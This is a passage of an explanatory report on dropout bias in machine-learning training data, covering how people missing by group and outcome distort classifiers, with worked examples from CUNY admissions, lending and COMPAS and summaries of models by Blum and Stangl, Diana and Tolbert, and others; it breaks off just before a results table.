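# Dropout bias in training data: how missing people distort learned models, and how reweighting corrects for it

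## What is dropout bias, and how do people go missing from training data?

Dropout bias is a distortion in the data that a computer program learns from to make predictions about people. It arises when some people are less likely than others to appear in the data, and their absence is related to the group they belong to, the outcome the program is meant to predict, or both. A program that learns only from the people who remain can be wrong about the whole population, and most wrong about the group that lost members.

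*Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (Diana and Tolbert, 2024) uses the City University of New York as an example. Suppose the university wants to predict which applicants will graduate. In ordinary years, it knows the outcome only for students it admitted. Many people from disadvantaged groups who would have succeeded may have been turned away or may never have applied, so they are missing from the data. For a few years in the 1970s, however, the university offered a place to every graduate of a New York City high school. Records from that period could serve as a complete sample and show who is missing in ordinary years.

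Diana and Tolbert date CUNY's open admissions programme from 1971 to 1975, but the article they quote, Clarion's *Revisiting open admissions at CUNY* (2018), describes those years as only the original timetable. A student strike in 1969 pushed the university's board to start in the fall of 1970. The number of first-time students rose from 19,959 in 1969 to 38,256 in 1972. Time's *Open Admissions* counted 9,000 new freshmen whom the old standards would have shut out. According to the CUNY Digital History Archive's *1970-1977 Open Admissions*, a fiscal crisis led to tuition fees in 1976, and tighter standards at the four-year colleges eroded the policy further.

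The sociologists David Lavin and David Hyllegard followed the students who entered CUNY between 1970 and 1972. *Study Links CUNY's Admissions Policy, Student Gains* (Ponessa, 1996) reports that, of roughly 100,000 students, more than 68,000 eventually graduated, and about 27,000 of those graduates would not have entered under the old rules. The old rules would therefore have kept about 40% of the eventual graduates out of the university's records. This figure is rough because accounts of the study disagree. Ponessa's totals imply that 68% of the students graduated, while *Disturbing Admissions*, a hostile commentary in City Journal, reports Lavin as saying that over 40% of all students failed.

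Even these years give a complete sample only of a narrowly defined population. They leave out everyone who never finished high school and every high-school graduate who did not enroll. The first years were also chaotic, with closed courses and too few seats, so students' chances then may differ from their chances in a calmer year. The results depend heavily on when the counting stops. According to the CUNY Digital History Archive, two-thirds of the students who entered in the early 1970s left within four years without a degree. But Inside Higher Ed reported that when Lavin and his colleague Paul Attewell checked on nearly 2,000 women from those classes almost thirty years later, more than 70% had graduated, and more than half of the minority women had needed over six years to earn a bachelor's degree. A data set that closed after six years would record many of these women as non-graduates,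 even though they later earned degrees.

The phrase "dropout bias" comes from Diana and Tolbert, who posted their paper in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They use it alongside "underrepresentation bias" and do not claim to have coined it. A dropout in this sense is an applicant who has no record in the data at all. A student who enrols in college and leaves without a degree does not count, because that student is in the data with a negative outcome. The term is also unrelated to dropout in neural networks, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units.

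### How a classifier learns from a sample

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into classes, usually two: will graduate or won't, will repay a loan or won't. The facts it uses about each person, such as grades, income or debts, are the features, and the outcome to be predicted is the label. A positive example is a person whose true outcome is the one of interest, such as repaying the loan. A group's base rate is its share of positive examples.

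Developers rarely have data on everyone. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) explain that developers usually choose a population, then collect features and labels from part of it. For a loan-approval system, they might choose all residents of a state or only people who have applied for loans before. The narrower choice already excludes anyone who never thought it worth applying. Suresh and Guttag call the population that developers set out to sample the "target population" and all the people to whom the model is later applied the "use population". In this report, "target population" always means what they call the use population.

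The standard way to pick a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means taking, from the rules on offer, the one with the lowest average error on the training sample. For m people with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the average error of a classifier h is

(1/m) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. What matters in use is a different quantity, the probability that h errs on a person drawn at random from the target population. If the training sample is itself a random draw from that population, the two numbers come close together as m grows. If people have dropped out, they need not. A would-be graduate with no record adds nothing to the sum, so mistakes about people like her count for less than they should, or for nothing.

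Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct this bias, because a larger filtered sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. The usual check on a finished model does not catch it either. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, developers split 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for a final test. All the records come from the same source, so anyone the source leaves out is missing from the test records as well as the training records.

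### Three ways of comparing groups

A low average error can hide a large difference between groups, and researchers have proposed several criteria for detecting such differences. Three are relevant here, and one table of invented counts illustrates them all. Suppose a college uses a classifier to admit or reject 100 applicants from each of two groups, and everyone's true outcome is known.

| | Group A | Group B |
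|---|---|---|
| Would graduate, admitted | 48 | 16 |
| Would graduate, rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Would not graduate, admitted | 8 | 40 |
| Would not graduate, rejected | 32 | 40 |

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive classifications at the same rate. The college meets this requirement because it admits 56 of 100 applicants from each group. Equal opportunity requires the classifier to accept truly positive people at the same rate in every group. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, express this as equal true positive rates. The college meets this requirement too, since it admits 48 of 60 truly positive applicants in group A and 16 of 20 in group B, or 80% of each.

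Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so that the prediction no longer depends on group once the true outcome is fixed. The classifier fails this requirement because it admits 8 of the 40 applicants in group A who would not graduate (20%) and 40 of the 80 in group B (50%). The college could fix this by admitting only 16 of those 80, but it would then admit 32 applicants from group B and 56 from group A, which violates demographic parity. The two criteria conflict because the base rates differ, at 60% in group A and 20% in group B.

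All of these rates are distorted when people are missing from the data. If the data leaves out the four members of group B who would graduate but whom the classifier rejects, the classifier appears to favour group B on equal opportunity, because it accepts all 16 of the remaining members who would graduate. Yet the classifier has not changed, and it still rejects four capable applicants.

### Missing people, missing values, wrong labels and small groups

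A gap in a person's record is a milder problem than a record that is missing entirely. If part of a loan applicant's credit history is blank, developers can often estimate it from the rest. An absent person has no row in the table, and nothing in the table shows that a row is missing.

Label bias is a different problem, in which the people are in the data but their recorded outcomes are wrong. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a form of measurement bias. For example, medical data sets often use a diagnosis as a proxy for having a condition, but doctors underdiagnose some groups more than others. Missing people and wrong labels need different remedies, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two hypothetical colleagues. One finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and the model improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks. The other finds that his hiring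 model seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings of the candidates and the new ratings are as biased as the old ones.

The nearest established term for dropout bias is representation bias. Suresh and Guttag define it as what occurs when the development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then generalises poorly to some of the people it is used on. They name three causes. First, developers may sample the wrong population, as when they train a model on data from Boston and use it in Indianapolis. Second, a group may be small. Pregnant people might make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, and a model will be less reliable for them even if the sampling is perfect. Third, the sampling method may fail to reach some people.

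Dropout bias is a form of uneven sampling. In the pregnancy example, nobody is missing, but pregnant people make up only 5% of a modest sample, which leaves few of them to learn from. Collecting more records of pregnant people would help, but correcting for unequal rates of absence would do nothing.

Not every gap in performance between groups is caused by people missing from the training data. In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* (2025), Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman trained models to detect diabetes and cardiovascular disease early, using data from the large Lifelines health study. They varied a subgroup's share of the training data from none to all, while keeping the sample size and the proportion of people with the disease fixed. Better representation by age seemed likely to narrow the performance gaps, but gaps by sex and education seemed unrelated to representation.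 However, because the proportion of people with the disease stayed fixed, the experiment could not show what happens when it is mainly the sick members of a group who go missing.

### Routes out of the data

Some people are missing from training data because they never applied, and the New York case shows how large this group can be when combined with those who were rejected. Others are missing because they were never screened or treated. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an infectious disease that could affect any adult, but for which medical data exist only for patients whose illness seemed serious enough to warrant further screening. A model trained on those records would have few mild cases to learn from. Data collected through smartphone apps can also under-represent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone.

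Other people can be reached but refuse consent, which researchers have measured in some health studies. Some join a long study but leave before it ends, which statisticians call attrition. Following up may not solve this, because people who respond to a second letter may be quite different from those who never answer. Earlier decisions also remove people from the data. For example, a loan applicant whom a bank turned down has no repayment history with that bank.

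The effect of missing people on a classifier depends on how closely their absence is related to the outcome. Phone ownership varies with age and income, but may have little to do with illness among people of the same age and income. Screening is much more closely related to the outcome, because the severity of a person's illness affects whether they get tested. Attrition can be weakly or strongly related to the outcome. One participant moves away for a job and another becomes too ill to attend, and the study's files may record both as a missed appointment.

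### Rubin's three classes of missingness

Statisticians were working on this problem long before it got its present name. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. His answer led to the now-standard division of missing data into three classes, which van Buuren explains plainly in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. The classes are usually attributed to Rubin, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that his 1976 paper never mentioned "missing completely at random".

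Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of being missing. If a college draws one applicant file in ten by lottery, the rest are missing for a reason unrelated to the applicants. This leaves the analyst with less information but doesn't skew it.

Data are "missing at random" when the chance of being missing is the same within groups defined by what the analyst has observed, though it may differ between groups. For example, a phone survey that reaches fewer people over 65 would qualify if the analyst knows everyone's age and the survey reaches the healthy and the sick equally well within each age band. In Rubin's formulation, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps must be the same whatever the missing values are. Seaman and colleagues stress that this condition describes the analyst's model of how the data went missing, which may differ from the true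 process.

In all other cases, data are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of being missing depends on something the analyst has not observed, possibly the missing value itself. Van Buuren's example is an opinion poll in which people with weaker opinions respond less often. The poll will make the public look more decided than it is, and the answers that would reveal the error are missing.

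This scheme fits missing people a little awkwardly because it relies on the observed part of a record, and an absent person has none. An analyst can treat absence as random within groups only if she knows how large the groups should be from an outside source, such as a census or a list of high-school graduates. She can then correct for label-independent dropout, which removes members of a group at the same rate whatever their outcome. In label-dependent dropout, the rate differs between positive and negative examples of the same group. People lost this way are missing not at random, and group sizes alone are not enough to correct for their absence.

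Suppose a college's records for one group show 25 graduates and 75 students who left without a degree. The records may include everyone, in which case a quarter of the group would graduate. But the group could also have included 75 would-be graduates, 50 of whom never got into the records, in which case half would graduate. An analyst with only these records cannot tell which is true.

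## How is non-random disappearance described mathematically?

In the example of the college whose records show 25 graduates and 75 non-graduates, the answer depends on one unknown number, the chance that a would-be graduate has a record. To express such chances in general, statisticians give each person in the target population a selection indicator S, which equals 1 if the person is in the data and 0 otherwise. The retention probability, P(S=1 | x, y, g), is the chance that someone with features x, true outcome y and group g appears in the data.

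For prediction, the quantity of interest is P(y | x, g), the probability of each outcome among members of a group who share the same features. A filtered sample shows only P(y | x, g, S=1). Bayes' rule connects the two, most simply in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a positive outcome divided by the probability of a negative one:

odds in the data = δ × odds in the population,

where δ = P(S=1 | x, y=1, g) / P(S=1 | x, y=0, g).

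If people with positive and negative labels are equally likely to stay, given the same features and group, then δ equals 1 and P(y | x, g) is the same in the data as in the population, no matter how many people are missing.

### What absence can depend on

Suppose a group includes 80 applicants with a B average, 40 of whom would graduate. If retention depends only on features, and half of all B-average applicants are missing, the data will contain about 20 future graduates and 20 others. The graduation rate at that grade is still about 50%, so P(y | x, g) is unchanged. But B-average applicants are now underrepresented in the group, so the group's base rate may be wrong.

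In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) call a quantity recoverable if the filtered data and the assumed causal structure together determine it. They proved that, without outside data, P(y | x) is recoverable if and only if S is independent of the outcome among people with the same features. If that condition fails, no method can estimate P(y | x) from the filtered data without further assumptions, even with unlimited data.

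The condition concerns the features the analyst has. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) lists income, education and disability status as variables that might determine who enters a medical data set, and allows for some to be unmeasured. If disability affects both a patient's health and her chance of being in the data, but the records omit it, δ can differ from 1 even if retention does not depend directly on the outcome.

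Retention that depends only on group also leaves P(y | x, g) unchanged. If a random half of group B is missing, the rest keeps the same base rate and mix of features, and only the group's share of the data shrinks. A model that ignores group membership is still affected, because it learns a blend of the groups that now leans towards group A. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) covers dropout that depends on both features and group, under the condition P(S=1 | x, g, y) = P(S=1 | x, g), which is "missing at random" applied to whole people.

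Some evidence suggests that dropout by group alone does little harm. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), removing growing shares of a disadvantaged group from several training sets, up to the entire group, mostly left gaps in equal opportunity about the same. In two cases the gap narrowed slightly when the whole group was removed. The effect was larger on the NIH data set, where the disadvantaged group had supplied nearly half of the training examples. The algebra explains only part of this, because once a whole group is gone, no data remain for estimating its P(y | x, g). A small effect must then mean that the pattern learned from other people carries over fairly well to the missing group.

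Retention that depends on the label is more damaging. If half of all future graduates are missing, whatever their group, the data will contain 20 of the 40 B-average graduates and all 40 non-graduates. The apparent graduation rate for B-average applicants falls from 50% to 33%, so the data no longer give the correct P(y | x, g), but they still give the correct odds ratio between feature values. If the odds of graduating are 4 for A-average applicants and 1 for B-average applicants in the population, they will be 2 and 0.5 in the data, and the ratio is 4 in both cases. For the same reason, medical researchers who run case-control studies, in which they recruit sick and healthy people separately, can measure how strongly a risk factor is associated with a disease, but not how common the disease is among people with the risk factor.

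When retention depends on group and label together, each group has its own δ. Favier, Calders and colleagues analyse this case in *How to be fair?* (2024), assuming that retention does not depend on features once group and label are fixed. Dropout then changes P(y | x, g) but preserves the ranking of people within a group, because it multiplies every member's odds by the same δ. Correcting the probabilities is therefore equivalent to moving the group's cut-off. With δ = 1/3, someone with a true 50% chance of graduating appears to have a 25% chance, so a college that wants to admit everyone whose true chance is above 50% should set that group's cut-off at an apparent 25%. If instead the missing graduates come mainly from those with the best grades, δ varies with x and even the ranking can be wrong.

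Favier and colleagues show that whether an analyst can test for such a filter using only the filtered data depends on what she believes about the population. If she believes that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to succeed, the filter would make the ratio of women's odds to men's the same at every degree level in the filtered data. In one of their toy data sets, the odds for men with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees are 0, 3/4 and 1, and those for women are 0, 1/2 and 2/3. The ratio is 2/3 wherever it is defined, so the filter is a possible explanation. In another, women's odds equal men's at the bachelor's level but are a quarter of men's at the master's level, which rules out the filter. If the analyst believes only that the two groups have equal base rates, no such test exists, because for any data she might see, some set of retention rates would explain it.

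### Two groups and one missing outcome

Equal base rates are central to the best-known model of this kind. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, divide a population into an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the whole. Each group has its own best classifier, the most accurate one that the available features allow. A person's true label disagrees with the best classifier's prediction with probability η, which is below 1/2. These disagreements come from people whose outcomes the features fail to predict, such as an applicant with poor grades who would still graduate, and not from mistakes in the records.

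The filter then discards each positive example of group B independently with probability 1 − β and keeps all other examples. In the odds formula, δ is β for group B and 1 for group A.

Blum and Stangl give an example in which the best classifier accepts half of group B, and η and β are both 1/3. Out of 180 members of group B, this classifier accepts 90, of whom 60 are truly positive and 30 are not. Filtering leaves about 20 of the 60 positives and all 30 negatives, so most of the remaining people the classifier would accept have negative labels. With η = 1/3, this reversal happens whenever β is below 1/2, and it can lead ERM to reject the whole group.

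This does not happen when η = 0. The odds at each x are then either zero or infinite, so multiplying them by β does not change them. Positive examples become rarer, but they never share a region with negative ones, so a large enough sample still shows where the boundary lies. In this model, dropout causes harm only when the features cannot fully predict the outcome.

A more general version has three parameters for group B. Positive examples stay with probability βPOS and negative examples with probability βNEG, and then each remaining positive example receives a negative label with probability ν. The order matters. Because the filtering comes first, a person's retention depends on her true outcome, whatever label she later receives. Among the people in group B whom the best classifier would accept, the data contain positive and negative labels in the proportion

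(1 − η)βPOS(1 − ν) : (1 − η)βPOSν + ηβNEG.

Missing people and wrong labels can offset each other and leave the base rate unchanged. In an example from Blum and Stangl, η is 0 and a quarter of group B is positive, so 800 people would include 200 positives and 600 negatives. The filter keeps all the positives (βPOS = 1) but only 200 of the negatives (βNEG = 1/3), and half of the positives are then mislabeled as negative (ν = 1/2). The data now show 100 positives out of 400, which matches the true base rate, so an analyst who compared base rates would detect neither problem.

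The model assumes that the best classifiers accept the same fraction p of each group and err at the same rate η. Both groups therefore have the base rate p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. Equal base rates are useful because, if group A is complete, its base rate shows what group B's should be. Blum and Stangl concede that assuming equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it with the example of alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. The assumption of equal error rates fails if, say, school grades predict graduation well for one group and poorly for the other. Blum and Stangl describe the model as stylized, though others have built on it. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023), for instance, uses its under-representation filter to stress-test fair classifiers on synthetic and real data.

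### People who belong to several groups

Blum and Stangl's two groups do not overlap, so their model cannot describe a woman who is missing partly because of her sex and partly because of her race. Diana and Tolbert allow k groups that may overlap and have different base rates, along with people who belong to none of them. Only positive examples can drop out. For each group i, βi is the probability that a positive example in that group stays in the data, and β0 is the same probability for positive examples overall.

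With k groups there are up to 2^k combinations of memberships, and each could have its own retention rate. Seven groups give 128 combinations, many with too few people for a reliable estimate. Diana and Tolbert avoid estimating each rate separately by assuming that group memberships are mutually independent in the whole population, among its positive members, and among the positive members who remain after filtering. The rate for any combination then follows from the k group rates and β0, so seven groups require eight numbers.

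The derivation takes a few lines. Let I be a set of groups, and consider positive people who belong to all of them. By Bayes' rule, their retention rate is

β0 × P(in all groups in I | y=1, S=1) / P(in all groups in I | y=1).

Independence among the retained positives turns the numerator into a product with one factor per group, and independence among all positives does the same for the denominator. Applying Bayes' rule again to each group shows that its pair of factors has the ratio βi/β0. The retention rate is therefore

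β0 × ∏(βi/β0) = β0^(1−|I|) ∏βi,

where |I| is the number of groups in I and the product runs over those groups.

In a hypothetical sample of 400 positive people, 100 are in neither of two groups, 100 are only in group 1, 100 are only in group 2 and 100 are in both. If each group a person belongs to halves their chance of staying, the data will contain 100, 50, 50 and 25 of them, or 225 in all. β0 is then 225/400 = 0.5625, and β1 and β2 are both 75/200 = 0.375. For people in both groups, the formula gives 0.375²/0.5625 = 0.25, matching the 25 out of 100 who remain.

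The formula is wrong for people who belong to the groups in I and no others. For group 1, it gives 0.375, the average over all 200 of its positive members, but those who belong only to group 1 stay at a rate of 0.5. For people in neither group, it gives 0.5625, although none are missing. Diana and Tolbert prove the formula for people who belong to at least the groups in I, but their correction uses it for people who belong to exactly those groups.

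Some combinations of retention rates are impossible under the assumptions. With β0 = 0.5 and β1 = β2 = 0.9, the formula gives 0.81/0.5 = 1.62 for people in both groups, which cannot be a probability. Such rates could easily occur in reality, however. Suppose each group contains 30% of positive people, with independent memberships, and a filter keeps nine in ten of those who belong to at least one group but only about one in twelve of everyone else. The overall rate is then about 0.5 and each group's rate is 0.9, but the memberships are no longer independent among the people who remain. The problem cannot arise if every named group has a retention rate at or below the average, since each factor βi/β0 is then at most 1.

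The formula also cannot represent a disadvantage specific to one combination of groups. If Black women are missing for a reason that affects neither Black men nor white women, their true rate will be lower than the formula predicts. Diana and Tolbert acknowledge that their model is closer to an additive view of intersectionality, in which disadvantages accumulate, than to an interactive one, in which they combine into something new. They initially assumed independence only for the dropout rates and tried to treat the logarithms of those rates as regression coefficients, but the usual error bounds did not apply because each person has a different mix of groups and the groups vary in size.

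### Checking independence in real data

Diana and Tolbert tested the assumption on three data sets that fairness researchers often use. Adult has 48,842 census records and a label for income above $50,000. COMPAS has 4,904 arrest records from Broward County, Florida, and a label for reoffending within two years. ACS Employment has 196,104 records from the American Community Survey and a label for having a job. The groups were women and several racial categories. For each pair of groups, they computed a correlation and ran a χ² test, which checks whether people belong to both groups more or less often than expected by chance.

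Many of the correlations were weak, but the χ² results were mixed. COMPAS had the highest proportion of pairs with statistically significant dependence, even though it is by far the smallest of the three data sets, which gives the test the least power. In all three data sets, slightly fewer pairs were significant among positive examples alone. This only weakly supports independence among positives, because dependence is harder to detect in a smaller sample.

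The authors note that pairwise tests cannot establish mutual independence, because three memberships can be independent in every pair and still be dependent together. The derivation also needs independence among the people who remain after filtering, but the authors reported no test for that group. Some dependence is built into the data because each person has only one recorded race. Someone listed as Black cannot also be listed as Asian, so those two memberships are not independent.

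The independence assumption matters less here because nobody belongs to more than two of the seven ACS groups. The groups are six racial categories and women, so only 14 of the 128 combinations can occur. For a Black woman, the formula only requires that being Black and being female are independent among positives, both before and after filtering. Sex and race suit this assumption well, though Diana and Tolbert warn that race and zip code would not.

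### Graphs of missing records

In both of these models, the outcome affects who stays. Often, though, people are missing because of an earlier decision by someone who did not know the outcome. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) describes such cases with causal graphs, in which an arrow from income to repayment means that income directly affects repayment. A past decision D plays the role of S. If a bank approved an applicant, her whole row is in the data, and if it turned her down, the row is missing.

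A bank might use an algorithm to approve loans based only on recorded features, such as income, and perhaps the applicant's group. In the causal graph, arrows run from income to repayment, from income to the decision, and from group to the decision. The decision and repayment are related only because income affects both, so they are independent among people with the same income. Suppose 80 of 100 high-income applicants would repay, as would 40 of 100 low-income applicants. The bank approves 90 of the high-income applicants and 30 of the low-income ones, choosing within each income level without regard to anything related to repayment. About 72 of the 90 and 12 of the 30 will repay. These are the true rates of 80% and 40%, so P(y | x), the probability of repayment given income, can be recovered from the approved applicants.

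Other quantities are distorted. High-income people make up half of the applicants but three-quarters of the data, and the bank can't recover the true share from the data alone. Error rates are also distorted. A classifier that accepts only high-income people would accept 80 of the 120 applicants who would repay, or 67%, but in the data it accepts 72 of 84, or 86%. An equal opportunity check on this data would therefore compare the wrong rates. This analysis also assumes that the bank approved some people at each income level. If it had rejected every low-income applicant, it would have no data for estimating their repayment rate.

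Small changes to the graph change the answer, as Goel and colleagues show in a series of propositions:

| How past decisions were made | Is P(y \| x, group) recoverable? |
|---|---|
| By algorithm, from recorded features and group | Yes |
| By algorithm, where group also affects the outcome directly | Yes, but the usual estimate of P(y \| x) without group is wrong |
| By a person who saw something unrecorded that affects the outcome only through recorded features | Yes |
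| By a person who saw something unrecorded that affects the outcome directly | No |

The distribution of features cannot be recovered in any row. The answers for human decisions stay the same when an algorithm advises the human decision-maker.

The last row covers many real decisions. For example, a judge can see whether a defendant's family has come to court, which may bear on whether the defendant will reoffend but does not appear in the data. In the lending example, suppose a loan officer picked the 30 low-income borrowers partly on an accurate impression of their reliability, and 20 of them repaid. The data would show a repayment rate of 67% among low-income people instead of 40%, and the records would look the same as those of a bank whose low-income applicants actually repay at 67%.

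The direction of an arrow also matters. Goel and colleagues point out that features sometimes result from the outcome, as when a person's skill determines her test score. Suppose coaching also raises scores, and interviewers favour coached applicants but do not record the coaching. Among people with the same score, those who were coached tend to be less skilled, so the people hired will be less skilled on average than those turned away. The usual estimate of skill from scores will then be wrong. If the arrow ran from score to outcome instead, the unrecorded coaching would not cause this error.

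Outside data can make some of these quantities recoverable. Bareinboim and colleagues show that P(y | x) can be recovered using additional variables c, such as age, if S is independent of the outcome among people with the same x and c. The analyst takes P(y | x, c) from the filtered data and P(c | x) from an unfiltered source, then averages P(y | x, c) over P(c | x). But if the outcome directly affects who stays, no choice of c will make S independent of it, and the analyst needs information about outcomes. To supply it, Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates, and Diana and Tolbert draw a small complete sample.

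## What does a classifier learn from the people who remain?

Suppose a filter removes only positive examples of group B and keeps each with probability β, whatever their features. Dropout then multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by β for everyone in the group. Take members of the group who share the same features and have a true chance p of being positive. Out of every 100, about 100βp positives and all 100(1 − p) negatives remain, so the share of positives in the data is

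βp / (βp + 1 − p).

A model flexible enough to fit group B separately will learn this number instead of p. To minimise its average error, it will predict "positive" whenever the number exceeds 1/2. That happens when βp > 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + β).

With no dropout, β is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. The threshold rises to 2/3 when half of the positives are missing, 3/4 when two-thirds are, and 10/11 when nine-tenths are. The table shows the effect for β = 1/3.

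| True chance of being positive | Chance in the filtered data | Decision | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | Accept | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 57% | Accept | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | Reject | 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 33% | Reject | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 18% | Reject | 40% | 40% |

The model's probabilities are too low in every row, but its decisions change only for people whose true chance lies between 1/2 and 3/4. How much accuracy the group loses therefore depends on how many of its members fall in that range.

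Now suppose that 300 members of group B have identical features and 200 of them are positive. A classifier has to treat all 300 alike, so its better choice is to accept them and make 100 errors. If β is 1/3, about 67 positives and all 100 negatives remain in the data. Positives are now a 40% minority, so ERM rejects all 300 people and is wrong about 200 of them. The true error doubles from one third to two thirds, and the true positive rate falls from 100% to zero.

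### Sudden collapse and gradual harm

These 300 people correspond to those the best classifier accepts in Blum and Stangl's example, where η and β are both 1/3. The other half of the group consists of 300 people the best classifier rejects, 100 of them positive. The filter leaves about 33 of those positives and all 200 negatives. Negatives now outnumber positives in both halves, so the rule with the lowest error on the filtered data rejects the entire group. That rule is wrong about 300 of the original 600 people, while the best classifier is wrong about 200.

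The collapse is sudden because everyone in this model has either a 1 − η or an η chance of being positive. Nothing changes until 1 − η falls below the threshold of 1/(1 + β), which happens when β drops below η/(1 − η). This cut-off is 1/2 for η = 1/3, but only 1/9 for η = 0.1.

When η = 0, the cut-off is zero, so no retention rate above zero causes a collapse. Most real data lie between these cases. People's chances vary widely, so as β falls, the threshold passes them a few at a time.

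The collapse also requires a classifier that can treat group B differently from group A. Blum and Stangl let the classifier use group membership or infer it from other features. They point out that if group A's best classifier were also best for group B, a developer could train it on group A alone and the bias would not matter.

For example, suppose 300 members of group A have the same features as the 300 people in group B, and 200 of them are also positive. A model that cannot tell the groups apart would be trained on 267 positives and 200 negatives, and would accept everyone. Even 100 such members of group A would produce a tie. A model that can identify group B would reject its members on the same data.

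### Tests of the formula

Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, derived the same shift independently of Blum and Stangl's model. They considered a filter that multiplies the odds of an outcome by a factor Δ greater than 1. Dropout among positives does this to the odds of the negative outcome, with Δ = 1/β. They proved that a model's predictions approach Δp/(Δp + 1 − p) as the training set grows, where p is the outcome's probability before filtering. The proof assumes that the model can learn any pattern in the data, that the training data cover every kind of person in the test data, and that no outcome is certain.

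They tested this on COMPAS records of 7,214 defendants, predicting rearrest from sex, race, type of charge, number of prior offences and whether the person was under 25. In each of 100 trials, they set aside a fifth of the records as a test set and resampled the women in the training set, giving those with a new arrest up to ten times the weight of the others. They used Bias Scan to search the test predictions for the subgroup whose risk the model most overestimated. For logistic regression, the scores for women almost exactly matched the theory. For random forests, they were slightly higher at large values of Δ, probably because few or no women without a new arrest remained for some combinations of features.

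The theory failed when the researchers distorted the data only for white women and used logistic regression. That model adds one effect for sex to one for race, so it could not represent a shift confined to white women. Instead it learned smaller shifts for all women and all white people, which distorted its predictions for Black women and white men too. Adding a term for white women restored the match with the theory. A model that is too simple can therefore spread the effects of dropout to groups that lost nobody.

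Ravishankar and colleagues also examined a less artificial filter, using 760,489 stops in which New York police officers suspected someone of carrying a weapon. They compared the full records with those that would exist if officers had made only the stops with at least a 10% chance of finding a weapon. The task was to predict from age, sex and borough whether the person stopped was Black. The distortion varied between kinds of people, but they summarised it with a single Δ, which reached 2.675. Measured bias was about 16% below the theoretical value, so the formula was a reasonable approximation even when its assumption of a constant rate was only roughly true.

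Engineers sometimes create this distortion deliberately. When an outcome such as fraud is rare, they may discard most examples of the common outcome to balance the training set. According to *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024), a model's probabilities need correction if the engineer discards only negative examples, but not if the discarded examples are a simple random sample. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) recommends correcting the probabilities after any such resampling if decisions will depend on them. An engineer knows how many examples she discarded, but the number lost to dropout is usually unknown.

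### Dropout that ignores the outcome

If dropout instead doesn't depend on the label, and each of the same 300 people stays with probability 1/3, about 67 positives and 33 negatives remain. Two-thirds of those remaining are still positive, and the classifier still accepts them all.

Dropout still removes information about the group, which matters if few members remain. The probability that negatives outnumber positives by chance is below one in a thousand with 100 people left, but about 26% with three.

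A shrinking group also loses influence over a shared model. Suppose test scores best predict graduation in group A and coursework grades best predict it in group B. A model that applies the same weights to everyone will rely more on test scores as members of group B go missing from the training data, even if the remaining members are representative of their group.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates these effects by dividing each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features. Bias arises when the model's typical prediction differs from the best one, for example because the model is too simple. Variance arises because the model's predictions depend on which random sample it was trained on. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their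 differences in noise, bias and variance. Collecting more data mainly reduces variance.

They tested this on the Adult data by training random forests on samples of different sizes to predict who earned more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. By extending the curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates, so small samples explained only part of the inequality.

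The largest group did not always receive the most accurate predictions. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, while white patients made up 70.8%.

These learning curves assume that the additional records come from the same distribution as the population of interest. When dropout depends on the label, more records from the filtered source would reduce variance but not the bias. The model would reject the 300 people in the example more consistently.

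Small samples can bias predictions as well as make them erratic. O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, argue that inference from few examples tends to underestimate how often the target outcome occurs, especially in minorities. They compared a measure based on this idea with how much a decision tree underpredicted the outcome in more than 70 subsets of the Adult and COMPAS data, and found correlations of 0.56 and 0.85. If they are right, even dropout that is unrelated to the label can make a model underpredict the target outcome for a group once few of its members remain.

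### Removing people and changing their labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, by Marina Ceccon and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of missing people and wrong labels. They studied eight pairings of a data set with a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, and left that attribute out of the models' inputs. In one set of experiments, they removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation data, regardless of outcome. In another, they kept everyone but relabelled the same percentages of the group's positive examples as negative. They left the test sets intact and repeated each experiment ten times.

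The table shows the equal-opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The results come from logistic regression on the six tabular pairings and neural networks on the two sets of medical images.

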